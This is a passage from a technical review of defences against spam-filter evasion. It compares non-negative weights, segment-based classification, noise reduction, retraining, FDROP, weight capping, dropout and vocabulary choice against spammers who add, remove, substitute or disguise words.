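|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | about 5% |
| 2006 | Non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | about 15% |
| 2007 | Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | under 1% |
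| 2007 | Non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | about 7% |

The last column is this report's own calculation from the published precision and recall, and assumes that the test mail had the same share of spam as the whole collection. The paper justifies the loss of accuracy by arguing that, for security products, missing an attack is better than raising a false alarm. That argument fits its malware detectors, which missed more malware but raised few extra false alarms, but not its spam filters, which missed more spam and also blocked more legitimate mail. The 2006 filter blocked about three times as much legitimate mail as before.

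The researchers didn't let their attacker remove words, though they acknowledge that removing spam-like words would still work. The non-negative filter missed 18% of the 2006 spam even without changes, so a spammer wouldn't have to remove any words from those messages. How many words a spammer would have to remove from the rest is unknown.

The constraint can make substitution less effective when the replacement is a good word. If it raises that word's weight to zero, the spammer still gains from removing the bad word but no longer gains from adding the good one.

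The accidental result came from MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program. Appending harmless content got 95.4% of malicious files past the ordinary version. It should have got none past the non-negative version, but 0.6% evaded detection. The researchers traced this to the padding that MalConv adds to bring every file up to a fixed length. The network had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious, and the appended content replaced some of it. Random bytes worked too, which shows that the files evaded detection because padding was lost, not because the new content looked harmless. The effect was small, but it is a measured case of an attack evading a non-negative detector by removing a bad feature, even though the attack was meant only to add features.

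A milder defence neutralises only some of the good words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to give common words a neutral spam probability of 0.5, because an attacker can guess that the recipient uses them. Words that an attacker is unlikely to guess keep their influence. In Graham's mailbox, "thanks" might become neutral while "Lisp" would still count in a message's favour. This keeps some of the evidence that a fully non-negative filter throws away. It doesn't help against removal, because spammers don't need to guess which words they wrote.

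### Whether it helps to force spammers into removal

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* argues that attackers add content because it is easy and effective. As evidence that this is the usual method, it cites a survey in which nine out of ten studies on evading detectors of malicious PDFs used only additions. The paper doesn't claim to solve spam, but argues that stopping additions is worthwhile in itself because it forces attackers to use methods that take more effort.

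Removing words is harder for a spammer than injecting them. A spammer can append the same seven words to every message in a campaign without reading any of them, but removal depends on the text of each message. The most suspicious words also tend to have the fewest synonyms. Rewording the sales pitch may reduce sales, whereas adding a paragraph leaves the pitch unchanged.

The size of the extra cost is harder to establish. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an estimate that a response rate of 0.001% could earn a spammer $25,000 on a $50 product. If the whole price is profit, that is 500 sales from 50 million messages (original calculation). Rewriting the advertisement once, by hand or with a language model, costs almost nothing compared with $25,000. The main cost would be lost customers. If the blander version put off one buyer in five, the spammer would lose $5,000.

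That is a real loss, and injection wouldn't have caused it. But a spammer whose original message no longer gets through will probably accept the blander version, because it still earns $20,000 and the original would now earn much less. So the defence may make spam less profitable without stopping it. For phishing the loss could be even smaller, because a phishing email has no product to name and may be more convincing when it is bland.

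The non-negative filter also blocks more legitimate mail than the ordinary one. If, following Graham, we count losing a legitimate message as ten times worse than receiving a spam, then on the 2006 figures the non-negative filter does less harm only when more than about 70% of spam carries enough good words to get past the ordinary filter. On the 2007 figures, the share is about 40% (original calculation). A different threshold would change these numbers, but the constraint clearly isn't worth adopting against an occasional attack. It is even less worthwhile if spammers respond by removing words, because the filter then misses spam it was supposed to catch and still blocks the extra legitimate mail.

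To limit the constrained filter's drawbacks, the paper suggests running the ordinary filter most of the time and switching to the constrained one when an attack seems to be under way. Unusually low confidence from the constrained model would signal an attack. Removal would be hard to detect this way because a message with "pills" removed scores lower in both models, as does a message that never had anything to do with pills.

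### Splitting a message into segments

Jorgensen and colleagues kept the negative weights of good words but tried to stop those words from cancelling out the bad ones. They classified an email as spam if any of its segments was spam. This rule comes from multiple instance learning, in which each training example is a group of items with a single label.

In practice, the filter uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that each segment is spam, then combines the estimates:

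P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

If one segment has a 95% probability of being spam, the whole email has at least a 95% probability, however innocent the rest looks. Two segments at 40% each give the email 64%, so the combined rule is a little stricter than blocking an email when any segment looks like spam.

How well the defence works depends on how the filter makes the segments. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods. The first cuts the email in half, and the second sorts its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups. The third, projection, makes one segment from the email's resemblance to the average spam and another from its resemblance to the average legitimate email. The fourth, subtraction, makes two segments by subtracting each average from the email's word values.

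They tested all four on 36,674 emails from TREC 2006, split by date into eleven batches. Each filter trained on one batch and classified the next, using 500 words. The attack inserted up to 500 words into half the spam, picking them at random from a list of 1,000 words much more common in legitimate mail. For each test, they set the threshold so that 90% of the messages a filter blocked were spam. The table gives the share of spam each filter caught.

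| Filter | No words added | 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Segments: words sorted by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Segments: halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Segments: projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Segments: subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| SVM | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Only half the spam contained added words, so a figure near 50% means that most of the altered messages probably got through. Sorting the words was the only method that held up well. *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters with Instance Differentiation*, a book chapter by the same group (Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge), reports the results without fixing the precision at 90%. There, the attack reduced the share of spam caught from 90.1% to 88.3% for the sorting filter and from 96.6% to 55.3% for logistic regression. The sorting filter therefore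 caught less spam than logistic regression when there was no attack.

Subtraction did no better than ordinary logistic regression because it also amounts to a linear filter (original derivation). Subtracting a fixed average from every message changes its linear score by a fixed amount. Both segments therefore have the score of the whole message plus a constant, and the combined probability rises and falls with that one score.

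Cutting emails in half has a different weakness, because the spammer controls where the words go. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the 500 good words through the spam, three before and three after every six words, the share of spam the filter caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. They also tested an attacker who knew all the training mail and vocabulary and added every available good word to all of the spam. The sorting filter then caught 74.3% and logistic regression 5.7%, and the researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

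None of these attacks removed a word, but the example filter can illustrate removal if each segment has the same weights and threshold as a whole message. When the spammer adds "meeting" and "thanks" to the example spam, the sorting method puts "cheap", "pills" and "order" in the spam-like segment, which scores 3.4, so the filter blocks the email. If the spammer removes "pills" instead, that segment scores 1.6, and the neutral segment, which contains only "today", scores 0.2. Both scores are below the threshold of 2.0, so the filter delivers the message.

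Cutting a message in half can make removal easier. If the spammer drops "cheap" and keeps "pills", the remaining three words score 2.6, and an ordinary filter still blocks them. But if the cut falls after "pills", one half scores 1.8 and the other 0.8, so neither looks like spam by itself. The real method would be somewhat harder to evade, since it combines the probabilities and learns its own weights for the segments. It still can't recover the missing word, and removing a bad word from a segment lowers both that segment's probability and the combined probability.

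To explain how sorting worked, Jorgensen and colleagues discarded the neutral and legitimate segments and classified each email by its spam-like words alone. Injection no longer had any effect, but the filter caught at most 75.7% of the spam. Ordinary logistic regression restricted to spam-like words caught at most 72.3%. About a quarter of the spam therefore contained too few bad words for these filters to catch, even before anyone removed any. A spammer who removes bad words is trying to get the other three-quarters past the filter in the same way. The filters used only 500 words and ignored most of the headers, so a larger filter would probably have done better.

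### Looking for text that doesn't belong

A filter could also try to find the injected words and ignore them. Jonathan Zdziarski, who wrote DSPAM, proposed doing this with Bayesian noise reduction, or "Dobly". Tony Meyer, writing to the developers of SpamBayes, explained that it compares the strength of each word's evidence with that of its neighbours and drops the words that look like noise. He said it was apparently quite successful for DSPAM.

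*RFE: "Dobly" noise reduction* (Mason, 2004), a request to add the method to SpamAssassin, contains a fuller description. Daniel Dai wrote an implementation in 2007 and explained his design there. The filter takes three consecutive words and rounds the spam probability of each to one of 20 levels, which gives at most 8,000 patterns. It counts how often each pattern occurs in spam and in legitimate mail to give the pattern its own spam probability. It ignores patterns with probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75 because they are too weak to use. In the rest, it drops any word whose probability differs from the pattern's by more than 0.3.

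Suppose three words in a row have spam probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, and messages with that pattern are spam 90% of the time (invented figures). The third word's probability is 0.8 below the pattern's, so the filter ignores that word, and a good word inserted into a sales pitch no longer lowers the score.

There is little evidence that this works. After Dai submitted his code, Mason wrote that the test results "seem quite bad", but added that the public test collection was old, from before spammers commonly added such text. Mail that contains little noise is a poor test of a method for removing it. Henry Stern had outlined a better test in 2004, which was to inject noise into clean spam and measure how accurately the filter removed it. Mozilla eventually closed a similar request, raccettura's *Bayesian Noise Reduction*, without adopting the method.

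Lowd and Meek doubted that detecting lists of unrelated words would work for long, because a spammer can replace the list with real paragraphs containing the same good words. In a long block of copied text, each word's neighbours are also good words, so comparing neighbouring words would reveal little unusual except where the copied text meets the advertisement.

Removal poses a more basic problem for any such detector because it leaves no foreign text to find. "Cheap, order today" contains only words the spammer would have used anyway. If the spammer disguises "pills" as "p1lls", the filter might drop the unfamiliar token as out of place, but that token had no weight, so dropping it doesn't bring back the 1.8 from "pills".

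Noise reduction could help the spammer if the filter follows the rule as Dai described it, because the rule can ignore out-of-place bad words as well as good ones. Suppose a spammer rewrites an advertisement in neutral business language but can't avoid one bad word. If that word has a spam probability of 0.85, its neighbours have 0.10 and 0.15, and the pattern is typical of legitimate mail, the filter ignores the bad word as noise. This follows from the design, but nobody appears to have tested it.

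### Retraining on altered spam

Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split their test mail into two sets of 5,000 messages and ran their word-by-word injection attack on the spam in the first set. They then added this set to the original 500,000 training messages. Because so few new messages would have had little influence, they duplicated them, trying between 1 and 100 copies, and kept the number that worked best. They then ran the attack on the second set. The table shows the change in how much spam each filter blocked, compared with before any attack.

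| Filter | Good words used | Attacked, before retraining | Attacked, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First found | 62.5% less | 0.02% more |
| Naive Bayes | Best found | 87.2% less | 1.4% more |
| Maximum entropy | First found | 99.8% less | 0.3% more |
| Maximum entropy | Best found | 99.9% less | 0.15% less |

The filters recovered almost completely, and they did slightly better than before on unaltered mail. Lowd and Meek call the experiment preliminary. They chose the number of copies based on performance on test mail, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. More importantly, the good words added to spam in both sets came from the same lists of 1,000. Lowd and Meek assume that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

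Later experiments by Jorgensen and colleagues support both the result and the caveat. When half the training spam contained 10 added good words, logistic regression caught about a third more spam under the 500-word attack. With 30 words in the training spam, adding good words to the test spam began to make it easier to catch. But they point out that this defence works only if spammers keep using words the filter has already seen in spam.

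Filter users had noticed the same thing in ordinary use. In *Re: spam with anti-bayesian parts*, Zdziarski (2004) wrote that adding random words made spam easier for modern filters to identify, and that text copied from news sites ended up having the same effect. In *Bayesian Dobly*, Seth Goodman (2004) reported that his SpamBayes database easily identified messages full of random words as spam, though he had a vague impression that they might score lower.

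Retraining works against injection because the injected words appear in the spam that users report, and each report moves those words closer to being bad words. Whether retraining also works against removal depends on what the spammer leaves in place of the bad word.

### What a filter can learn from a disguised word and from a missing one

The naive Bayes formula from earlier shows the difference. In each row of the next table, spammers change how they write, and the filter then recalculates the word's weight from the new mail. The percentages are invented, except for the starting frequencies of "meeting" and "pills", which match the earlier examples.

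| What spammers do | Word | Share of spam, before and after | Share of legitimate mail | Weight, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inject a good word | meeting | 5% → 15% | 15% | −1.2 → 0.0 |
| Disguise "pills" | p1lls | 0% → 8% | 0.01% | none → 6.8 |
| Replace "pills" | tablets | 1% → 9% | 1% | 0.0 → 2.3 |
| Omit "pills" | pills | 11% → 3% | 2% | 1.8 → 0.4 |

Obfuscation gives the filter the most to learn from, as Graham's figures for "V1agra" suggested, but spammers can respond by changing the disguise. With two possible substitutes for each of its five letters, "pills" has 242 altered spellings (3⁵ − 1), and each one must appear in reported spam before the filter can give it a weight. Jorgensen and colleagues left obfuscated words out of their experiments partly because there are so many ways to disguise a word.

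Substitution also leaves a word in the message, but other people use that word too. If the filter learns that "tablets" is now common in spam, it will also count the word against mail from a pharmacist or a computer shop. The filter could more easily learn clumsy synonyms such as "locomote" without blocking much legitimate mail, since few people write them.

Clean omission creates no new token and weakens an old one. As "pills" disappears from spam, it becomes weaker evidence of spam, and retraining gradually lowers its weight from 1.8 to 0.4. The filter could then let through spam that it used to block. A message with "pills", "order" and "today" scored 2.6 before retraining and scores 1.2 afterwards if the other weights stay the same. A spammer could therefore omit a word until its weight has dropped and then start using it again. A filter that kept its older training mail would lower the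 weight more slowly, but it would also be slower to learn about new disguises and injected words.

If many spam messages now read "cheap, order today", retraining may raise the weights of those three words. Raising "order" from 0.6 to 0.8 is enough to bring the message up to 2.0 and block it. Retraining can therefore help against omission, but only by raising the weights of words that ordinary people also use. If a shop sends a customer a genuine message that contains "cheap", "order" and "today", it has exactly the same word vector as the spam, so no choice of weights can block one and deliver the other.

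Nobody seems to have repeated Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment on spam with words removed instead of added. The closest test is the retraining by Afane and colleagues, but their language model added legitimate-sounding words as it removed suspicious ones, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the additions.

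## Defences built for missing words

Researchers have also designed linear filters to tolerate some missing words. One approach spreads the evidence over many words during training, so that a spam message still scores above the threshold after losing a few of them. This works against omission, substitution and obfuscation, but only up to a limited number of words. Another approach recognises whatever the spammer put in the bad word's place. This can completely cancel the effect of substitution or obfuscation, but it can't help if the spammer omits the word.

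### How FDROP chooses its weights

Globerson and Roweis called their training method FDROP. It builds on the test for K removals described earlier by looking, during training, for weights that still classify the training messages correctly after K deletions. They also wanted to handle words that disappear without an attack. A word such as "hurricane" may be a strong sign of spam one month and disappear from spam the next, and a filter that relied on it would get worse.

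The method treats training as a game between two players. The designer chooses the weights, and an opponent who can see them then deletes K features from each training message, choosing the ones whose removal does the most damage. The opponent can delete different words from different messages but can't alter the threshold.

An ordinary SVM measures how far each message is on the correct side of the threshold. For spam, this margin is the score minus the threshold, and for legitimate mail it is the threshold minus the score. A message with a margin of at least 1 adds nothing to the SVM's penalty. Otherwise it adds 1 minus the margin, which is called the hinge loss. FDROP calculates the same loss after the opponent's move:

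worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − margin + sum of the K largest contributions to the margin)

In a spam message, the largest contributions come from the heaviest bad words. In a legitimate message, they come from the good words with the most negative weights. FDROP then chooses the weights that minimise

½(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) + C × (sum of the worst-case losses)

where C sets the balance between keeping the weights small and classifying the training messages correctly.

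As an original example, suppose the training set contains the example spam and a legitimate message with the words "order", "today" and "thanks", and K is 1. The table compares the losses under the original weights with those under a filter that gives each of the four bad words a weight of 0.9.

| Message | Loss with original weights | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, intact | 0 | 0 |
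| Spam, worst word deleted | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Legitimate, intact | 0 | 0.1 |
| Legitimate, worst word deleted | 0 | 0.8 |

On the intact messages, the original weights have the lower total loss, 0 against 0.1. After the deletions, the equal weights have a slightly lower total, 1.1 against 1.2. Their sum of squares is also smaller, so FDROP would select them over the original weights.

But spammers have no reason to get a legitimate message blocked by deleting "thanks" from it. If the opponent could attack only the spam, the totals would be 0.4 for the equal weights and 1.2 for the original ones, a much clearer preference. FDROP therefore gives up some protection against altered spam by also preparing for deletions from legitimate mail. This may help against word injection, because deleting good words in training makes the filter rely less on any one of them, so each injected word should lower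 the score by less.

### Turning the game into a problem a computer can solve

If the weights are fixed, the worst deletion is easy to find, because the opponent removes the K features with the largest contributions. But the weights keep changing during training, and the worst deletion changes with them. Checking every possible deletion would be impractical, since there are about 43 billion ways to choose 10 features out of 57.

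Globerson and Roweis avoid the search with a standard result from linear programming. Each cut-off z gives a total of K × z plus the amount by which each larger contribution exceeds z. The smallest total over all values of z equals the sum of the K largest contributions. In the example spam, the contributions are 1.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. With K = 2, a cut-off of 1.0 gives 2 × 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.8, which is the sum of 1.8 and 1.0. A cut-off of 0 or 1.8 gives 3.6.

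This replaces the opponent's maximisation with a minimisation, so the training program can set the cut-offs and weights together. The result is a quadratic program, which minimises a quantity containing squared terms, subject only to linear constraints. Standard software can find the best solution without stopping at a local minimum that is worse.

FDROP's drawback is the number of variables it needs. It has roughly one for every combination of a message and a word, while an ordinary SVM has roughly one per message plus one per word. Globerson and Roweis considered FDROP feasible for about 1,000 messages and 1,000 words. For a training set as large as Lowd and Meek's, with 500,000 messages and 290,000 features, it would need about 145 billion variables (original calculation). Later researchers found faster ways to train the same kind of filter.

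They also considered an opponent who must delete the same words from every message. This is closer to a spammer who drops "pills" from a whole campaign, but it is harder to compute. A filter that withstands K deletions chosen separately for each message also withstands K shared ones, so FDROP covers this case too.

### FDROP's tests on spam

Globerson and Roweis tested FDROP on two email collections. The public SpamBase collection contains 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam, described by 57 features that are mostly word counts. The other contains 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, 40% of them spam, with a vocabulary of 185 terms. In both tests, they trained the filters on 50 messages, used another 200 to choose the settings, and measured errors on 300 more after deleting up to 50 features from each test message.

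On SpamBase, FDROP made fewer errors than a linear SVM. On the private collection, it did better with up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both filters ended up with an error rate of about 40%, which is what a filter would get by delivering everything, because about 40% of the messages were spam.

These tests don't measure what happens when a spammer chooses which words to delete. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) repeats the SpamBase test and describes its deletions as random, drawn from the features present in each message. In the four-word example, deleting one random word gets the message past the filter only a quarter of the time, when that word is "pills". A spammer who knows the weights would delete "pills" and succeed every time. Random deletion can even hurt the spammer by removing a good word, which raises the message's score.

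The difference also appeared in a test on handwritten digits, where Globerson and Roweis deleted random pixels. For one pair of digits with 50 pixels deleted, FDROP did best when they trained it against about 25 worst-case deletions. Training it against 50 would have made it too cautious.

FDROP also beat the SVM on SpamBase when no features were deleted, so part of its advantage there had nothing to do with missing words. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the SVM had overfitted its small training set, or that the mail had changed over time. With thousands of training messages, an ordinary filter might have narrowed the gap. In the digit experiment, the examples used to choose K had lost the same number of pixels as the test images, and the spam tests appear to have followed the same procedure. A real filter's owner wouldn't have this advantage, because they wouldn't know in advance how many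 words spammers would remove.

In an artificial test in the same paper, Globerson and Roweis did target an important feature. They generated data with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, and deleted that one from a growing share of the test examples. The SVM's error rate rose, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant.

### Limiting the size of every weight

Dekel and Shamir tried to spread the evidence more evenly than FDROP does. Both FDROP and an ordinary SVM penalise the sum of the squared weights, which still allows one large weight if the others are small. Dekel and Shamir instead capped the size of every weight, positive or negative, and also trained the filter against simulated deletions.

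An artificial dataset illustrates the danger of relying on a few features. It had 20 ordinary features, which could predict the label with an error rate of about 20% at best, and two more that were exact copies of the label. With one copy deleted, neither the SVM nor the new method made any errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error rate was 47.7%, close to chance, while the new method's was 22%. The SVM had put nearly all its weight on the two copies and had learned almost nothing from the other features.

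Limiting every weight to a maximum size c also limits the spammer, because n changes can then lower the score by at most n × c, whether the spammer removes words, adds them or does both (original derivation). With a maximum of 0.9, a message that scores 3.6 against a threshold of 2.0 stays blocked after any single change. This slows down both attacks, but unlike a non-negative filter, it doesn't stop injection completely, because a spammer can keep adding good words.

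The maximum can also reduce accuracy. If the training program lowered "pills" from 1.8 to 0.9 and "cheap" from 1.0 to 0.9 without raising any other weights, the example spam would score only 2.6, and removing either word would still get it past the filter. The method needs enough other evidence to make up the difference. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, a longer version of the same work, call this redundancy a precondition for their approach. A long advertisement probably has plenty of redundancy, but a message that contains only "cheap pills" and a link has very little.

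Dekel and Shamir also gave each feature a value and limited the total value the attacker could delete, rather than the number of features. They used the values to represent how informative a feature was, but a spam filter could use them to represent how reluctant a spammer would be to lose a word (this application is original to this report). If "pills" had a value of 5 and the attacker's limit was 3, the simulated attacker could never delete it. The filter could then safely give "pills" a large weight and spread the rest of the weight over words that are easier to replace. This would work only if the spammer couldn't easily disguise "pills" instead.

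### Tests with targeted deletions

Dekel and Shamir ran two kinds of test on SpamBase. The first copied the FDROP experiment's setup of random deletions and 50 training messages, and their method did substantially better than both FDROP and the SVM. In the second, they used most of the collection for training, and a simulated attacker deleted the most useful features from each test message, up to a limit. Their methods again beat the SVM, but this comparison didn't include FDROP.

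Dekel and colleagues added a comparison with FDROP the following year, using a faster version that another group had developed. Under targeted deletion on SpamBase, the new methods outperformed the SVM but were indistinguishable from FDROP. Dekel and colleagues attribute the tie to the moderate redundancy of the spam data, which left little room for improvement. The new methods did better than FDROP on images of handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels often carry the same information.

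This is stronger evidence than the random tests gave that spreading the weights helps against bad word removal, because the attacker knew the weights and used them to choose the features. However, the attacker altered every test message, deleting bad words from spam and good words from legitimate mail. The error rates therefore include legitimate messages that were misclassified after losing good words, which wouldn't happen in a real attack. SpamBase also has only 57 features, far fewer than a working filter, so there may be few other words to share the weight of the strongest ones. A filter with 20,000 words might benefit more, but spammers would also have more ways to reword a message.

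The first of Dekel and colleagues' two methods would take a lot of time and memory to train on a large vocabulary. Its running time grows with the square of the number of features, and a digit dataset with 784 features required a server with 16 gigabytes of memory. Their second method adapts the perceptron, a simple algorithm that processes the training messages one at a time and adjusts the weights after mistakes. It needs much less memory and is easier to implement, though it seems to be slightly less accurate when features are deleted.

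Dekel and colleagues think spreading the evidence makes such a filter last longer, but they don't claim it will last indefinitely. If spammers keep removing words, the owner will eventually need new features and a new filter.

### Dropout training

Dropout training prepares a filter for random deletions rather than the worst possible ones, as FDROP does. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) imagine making infinitely many copies of each training message and deleting each word from each copy with probability q. They scale up the remaining words to keep the average score the same. They can calculate the average loss over these copies directly, so they don't have to create them.

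The calculation is simplest for a filter trained to give spam a score near +1 and legitimate mail a score near −1, with the squared difference as the loss. For a message whose entries are ones and zeros, their formula reduces to

average loss = (score − target)² + [q / (1 − q)] × (sum of the squared weights of the words in the message)

The second term spreads the weight across words. The squared weights of the four bad words in the example spam add up to 4.64. Four equal weights of 0.9 would give the same score, but their squares add up to 3.24. Training therefore favours equal weights when both sets of weights classify the messages equally well. The second term is multiplied by 1 when q = 0.5 and by 9 when q = 0.9.

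The 2014 experiments included text but no spam. On Amazon reviews, which the classifier had to label as positive or negative, dropout reduced errors by up to 22%. The best deletion rates were around 80% to 90%, and errors increased sharply above 90%. The researchers didn't delete any words from the test reviews, so the result shows that dropout can improve accuracy on ordinary text but doesn't show that it protects against removal. It is still encouraging for spam filters, because a defence that improves normal accuracy does no harm when there is no attack.

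Van der Maaten and colleagues tested resistance to deletion by removing random pixels from images of handwritten digits. Logistic regression with dropout made fewer errors than FDROP at every deletion rate. With half the pixels missing, it made 60% fewer errors than logistic regression without dropout. Chen, Zhu and colleagues developed a related method for linear SVMs in *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014). Their method also beat FDROP on these images once more than 10% of the pixels were missing.

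Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that it is better to prepare for average deletions than for the worst case, which they consider very unlikely in practice. That is reasonable for a broken camera, where the missing pixels aren't selected for their importance, but a spammer chooses which words to remove. The tests used exactly the kind of deletion that dropout simulates in training, so they give no reason to think that dropout would also beat FDROP against an attacker who removes the bad words with the largest weights.

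Random deletion might be a fair model for some spam. Van der Maaten and colleagues point out that an author often leaves out a typical word by using a synonym. A spammer who rewords a message without knowing anything about the filter would be somewhere between this innocent author and the fully informed attacker. To find out which method works better against such a spammer, researchers would have to train filters with FDROP and dropout on the same spam and test them on real rewritten messages.

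### Choosing a vocabulary that is hard to evade

The methods described so far change only a filter's weights, but Zhang and colleagues changed its vocabulary. Designers often discard most words to make a filter faster. This can make the filter easier to evade, even if it stays as accurate as before, because its decisions then depend on fewer words.

One way to see the problem is to measure how evenly a filter spreads its weights. Zhang and colleagues describe an existing measure, weight evenness, that runs from 0 when a single word has all the weight to 1 when every weight has the same size. To calculate it for a filter with d words, sort the weights by absolute size, largest first. Let F₁ be the share of the total held by the largest weight, F₂ the share held by the two largest, and so on. Then

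evenness = 2/(d − 1) × [d − (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_d)]

The six weights in the example filter have an evenness of 0.63. If the four bad words each had a weight of 0.9, the evenness would be 0.91 (original calculation).

For their own method, they used a more direct measure called hardness of evasion. This is the smallest number of words an attacker would have to change to get a spam message through, averaged over all the spam. The example message requires one change with the original weights and two with the equal ones.

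Their method builds a vocabulary one word at a time. At each step, it tries adding every remaining word, trains a filter on each enlarged vocabulary, and estimates both its accuracy and its hardness of evasion. It keeps the word with the best combined result:

accuracy + λ × hardness of evasion

A larger λ puts more emphasis on security. Zhang and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and settled on 0.5. They were willing to lose at most 1% of the spam caught when there was no attack, with the threshold set to block 1% of legitimate mail.

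They tested the method on the TREC 2007 collection, which has 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam messages. In each of five runs, they drew 2,500 messages of each kind and used half the sample for training and half for testing. They compared their vocabularies with ones chosen for accuracy alone, at sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words.

Without an attack, results for the two kinds of vocabulary did not differ significantly. When the attacker could change up to 20 words in each message, the filters with the security-based vocabularies always caught significantly more spam, whether the attacker knew the filter or had to work from a substitute trained on 500 messages. At least on this collection, the added security therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all.

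Computing time was higher. Building vocabularies of every size up to 499 words from a list of 500 requires testing about 125,000 candidate vocabularies, and five-fold cross-validation brings the total to more than 600,000 trained filters (original calculation). Zhang and colleagues therefore first cut the vocabulary to 500 words. They used an ordinary method that does not account for attackers, so the cut may have removed words that would have made the filter harder to evade.

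The experiment also doesn't show that the filters became harder to evade by removal, because the attacker could add words too. In an invented example, a spammer can evade one filter by adding three words or removing six, and a second filter by adding five or removing five, and no mix of additions and removals needs fewer changes. Hardness of evasion is 3 for the first filter and 5 for the second, but the second is easier to evade by removal. A designer mainly worried about removal could calculate the measure with additions forbidden, or combine the measure with a non-negative filter, which makes additions useless.

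### Why a small vocabulary helps a spammer who uses synonyms

Vocabulary size matters even more when the spammer replaces words instead of deleting them. Suppose a filter's full vocabulary includes both "pills", with a weight of 1.8, and "tablets", with a weight of 1.3 (invented figures). Replacing "pills" with "tablets" lowers the example spam's score only from 3.6 to 3.1, and the filter still blocks it.

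Now suppose the designer drops "tablets" from the filter to save space. This might hardly affect accuracy on past mail, since most spam that mentions tablets probably contains other bad words. But the same replacement now lowers the score to 1.8, because the filter no longer counts "tablets", and the message gets through. Li and Vorobeychik studied this kind of attack, which they called feature cross-substitution, in 2014.

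Hardness of evasion doesn't fully capture this advantage. The simulated attacker can delete "pills" without replacing it, so keeping "tablets" in the vocabulary doesn't help the filter in the simulation. A real spammer who has to tell readers what is for sale needs some word for the product, and a filter whose vocabulary includes all the likely ones is harder to evade. To account for this, the simulation would have to make the attacker replace any word it deleted that the advertisement needed.

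Keeping every synonym in the vocabulary helps only if each one appears in enough training spam to get a high weight. Grouping "pills" and "tablets" under one entry avoids this problem because the filter learns a single weight from occurrences of both words.

However, innocent uses of the milder word now count as evidence of spam. Suppose "pills" occurs in 11% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, "tablets" occurs in 1% of each, and no message contains both. The shared entry then occurs in 12% of spam and 3% of legitimate mail, which gives it a naive Bayes weight of about 1.5 (original calculation). Separately, "pills" had a weight of 1.8 and "tablets" had a weight of zero. The score of a computer shop's message containing "tablets", "order" and "today" would rise from 0.8 to about 2.3, and the filter would block it.

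A designer therefore has to decide how broad each group should be. Narrow groups miss replacements such as "medication", while broad ones make more ordinary mail look suspicious. Grouping also depends on recognising a replacement word, and a language model that rewrites the whole sentence may convey the offer without using any word from the group.

### Recovering disguised words

Obfuscation leaves a filter more evidence, because the disguised word must stay readable. Spelling normalisation tries to undo the disguise before the filter looks up any words. It can delete invisible characters, remove HTML inside a word, strip accents, and convert look-alike symbols back into letters. If it turns "p1lls" into "pills", the entry in the word vector becomes 1 again and the score regains the full 1.8.

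This can be much more efficient than learning each disguise from reported spam. "Pills" has four different letters, so if each has two possible substitutes, eight replacement rules can undo all 242 altered spellings (original calculation), including those no user has reported yet.

Some disguised words are ambiguous. "P*lls" could stand for "pills", "polls" or "pulls", and a rule that treated any word one letter away from "pills" as a disguise for it would also catch "bills" and "mills". The filter can avoid many of these mistakes by correcting only strings that aren't ordinary words.

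Normalisation can also discard useful evidence. In Graham's mailbox, "V1agra" was a stronger sign of spam than "Viagra", so converting "V1agra" to "Viagra" would have lowered the spam score. A filter can keep both signals by restoring the word and adding a separate feature that records the disguise. Few legitimate senders disguise their words, so that feature would probably get a positive weight.

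A filter can also recognise disguised words by using short sequences of characters as features, such as every run of three, instead of whole words. "Mortgage" contains six of these: "mor", "ort", "rtg", "tga", "gag" and "age". If a spammer writes "mortg4ge", the first three survive and still count towards the score, whereas a whole-word filter would lose all the evidence from the word. The filter remains linear because it still adds one weight for each feature present.

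The protection is weaker for short words. "Pills" contains only "pil", "ill" and "lls", and "p1lls" keeps just the last. That sequence also occurs in "calls", "bills" and "skills", so it is unlikely to have a large weight. A spammer can also alter several letters, or put symbols between all the letters so that no original sequence survives. Normalisation would handle inserted symbols better, because it removes them first.

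Neither method helps when a spammer replaces a word with a different one or leaves it out. "Tablets" is spelled correctly and shares no three-letter sequence with "pills". "Cheap, order today" contains no misspelling to correct and no fragment of "pills" to recognise.

Undoing disguises could still make removing words less attractive, because disguise is the only form of removal that preserves the whole advertisement. A spammer who can't write "p1lls" has to find another word for the product or name it only on the linked page, and may lose customers either way. A filter trained to withstand a few missing words would then have a better chance of working, since the spammer would have more reason to remove as few as possible.
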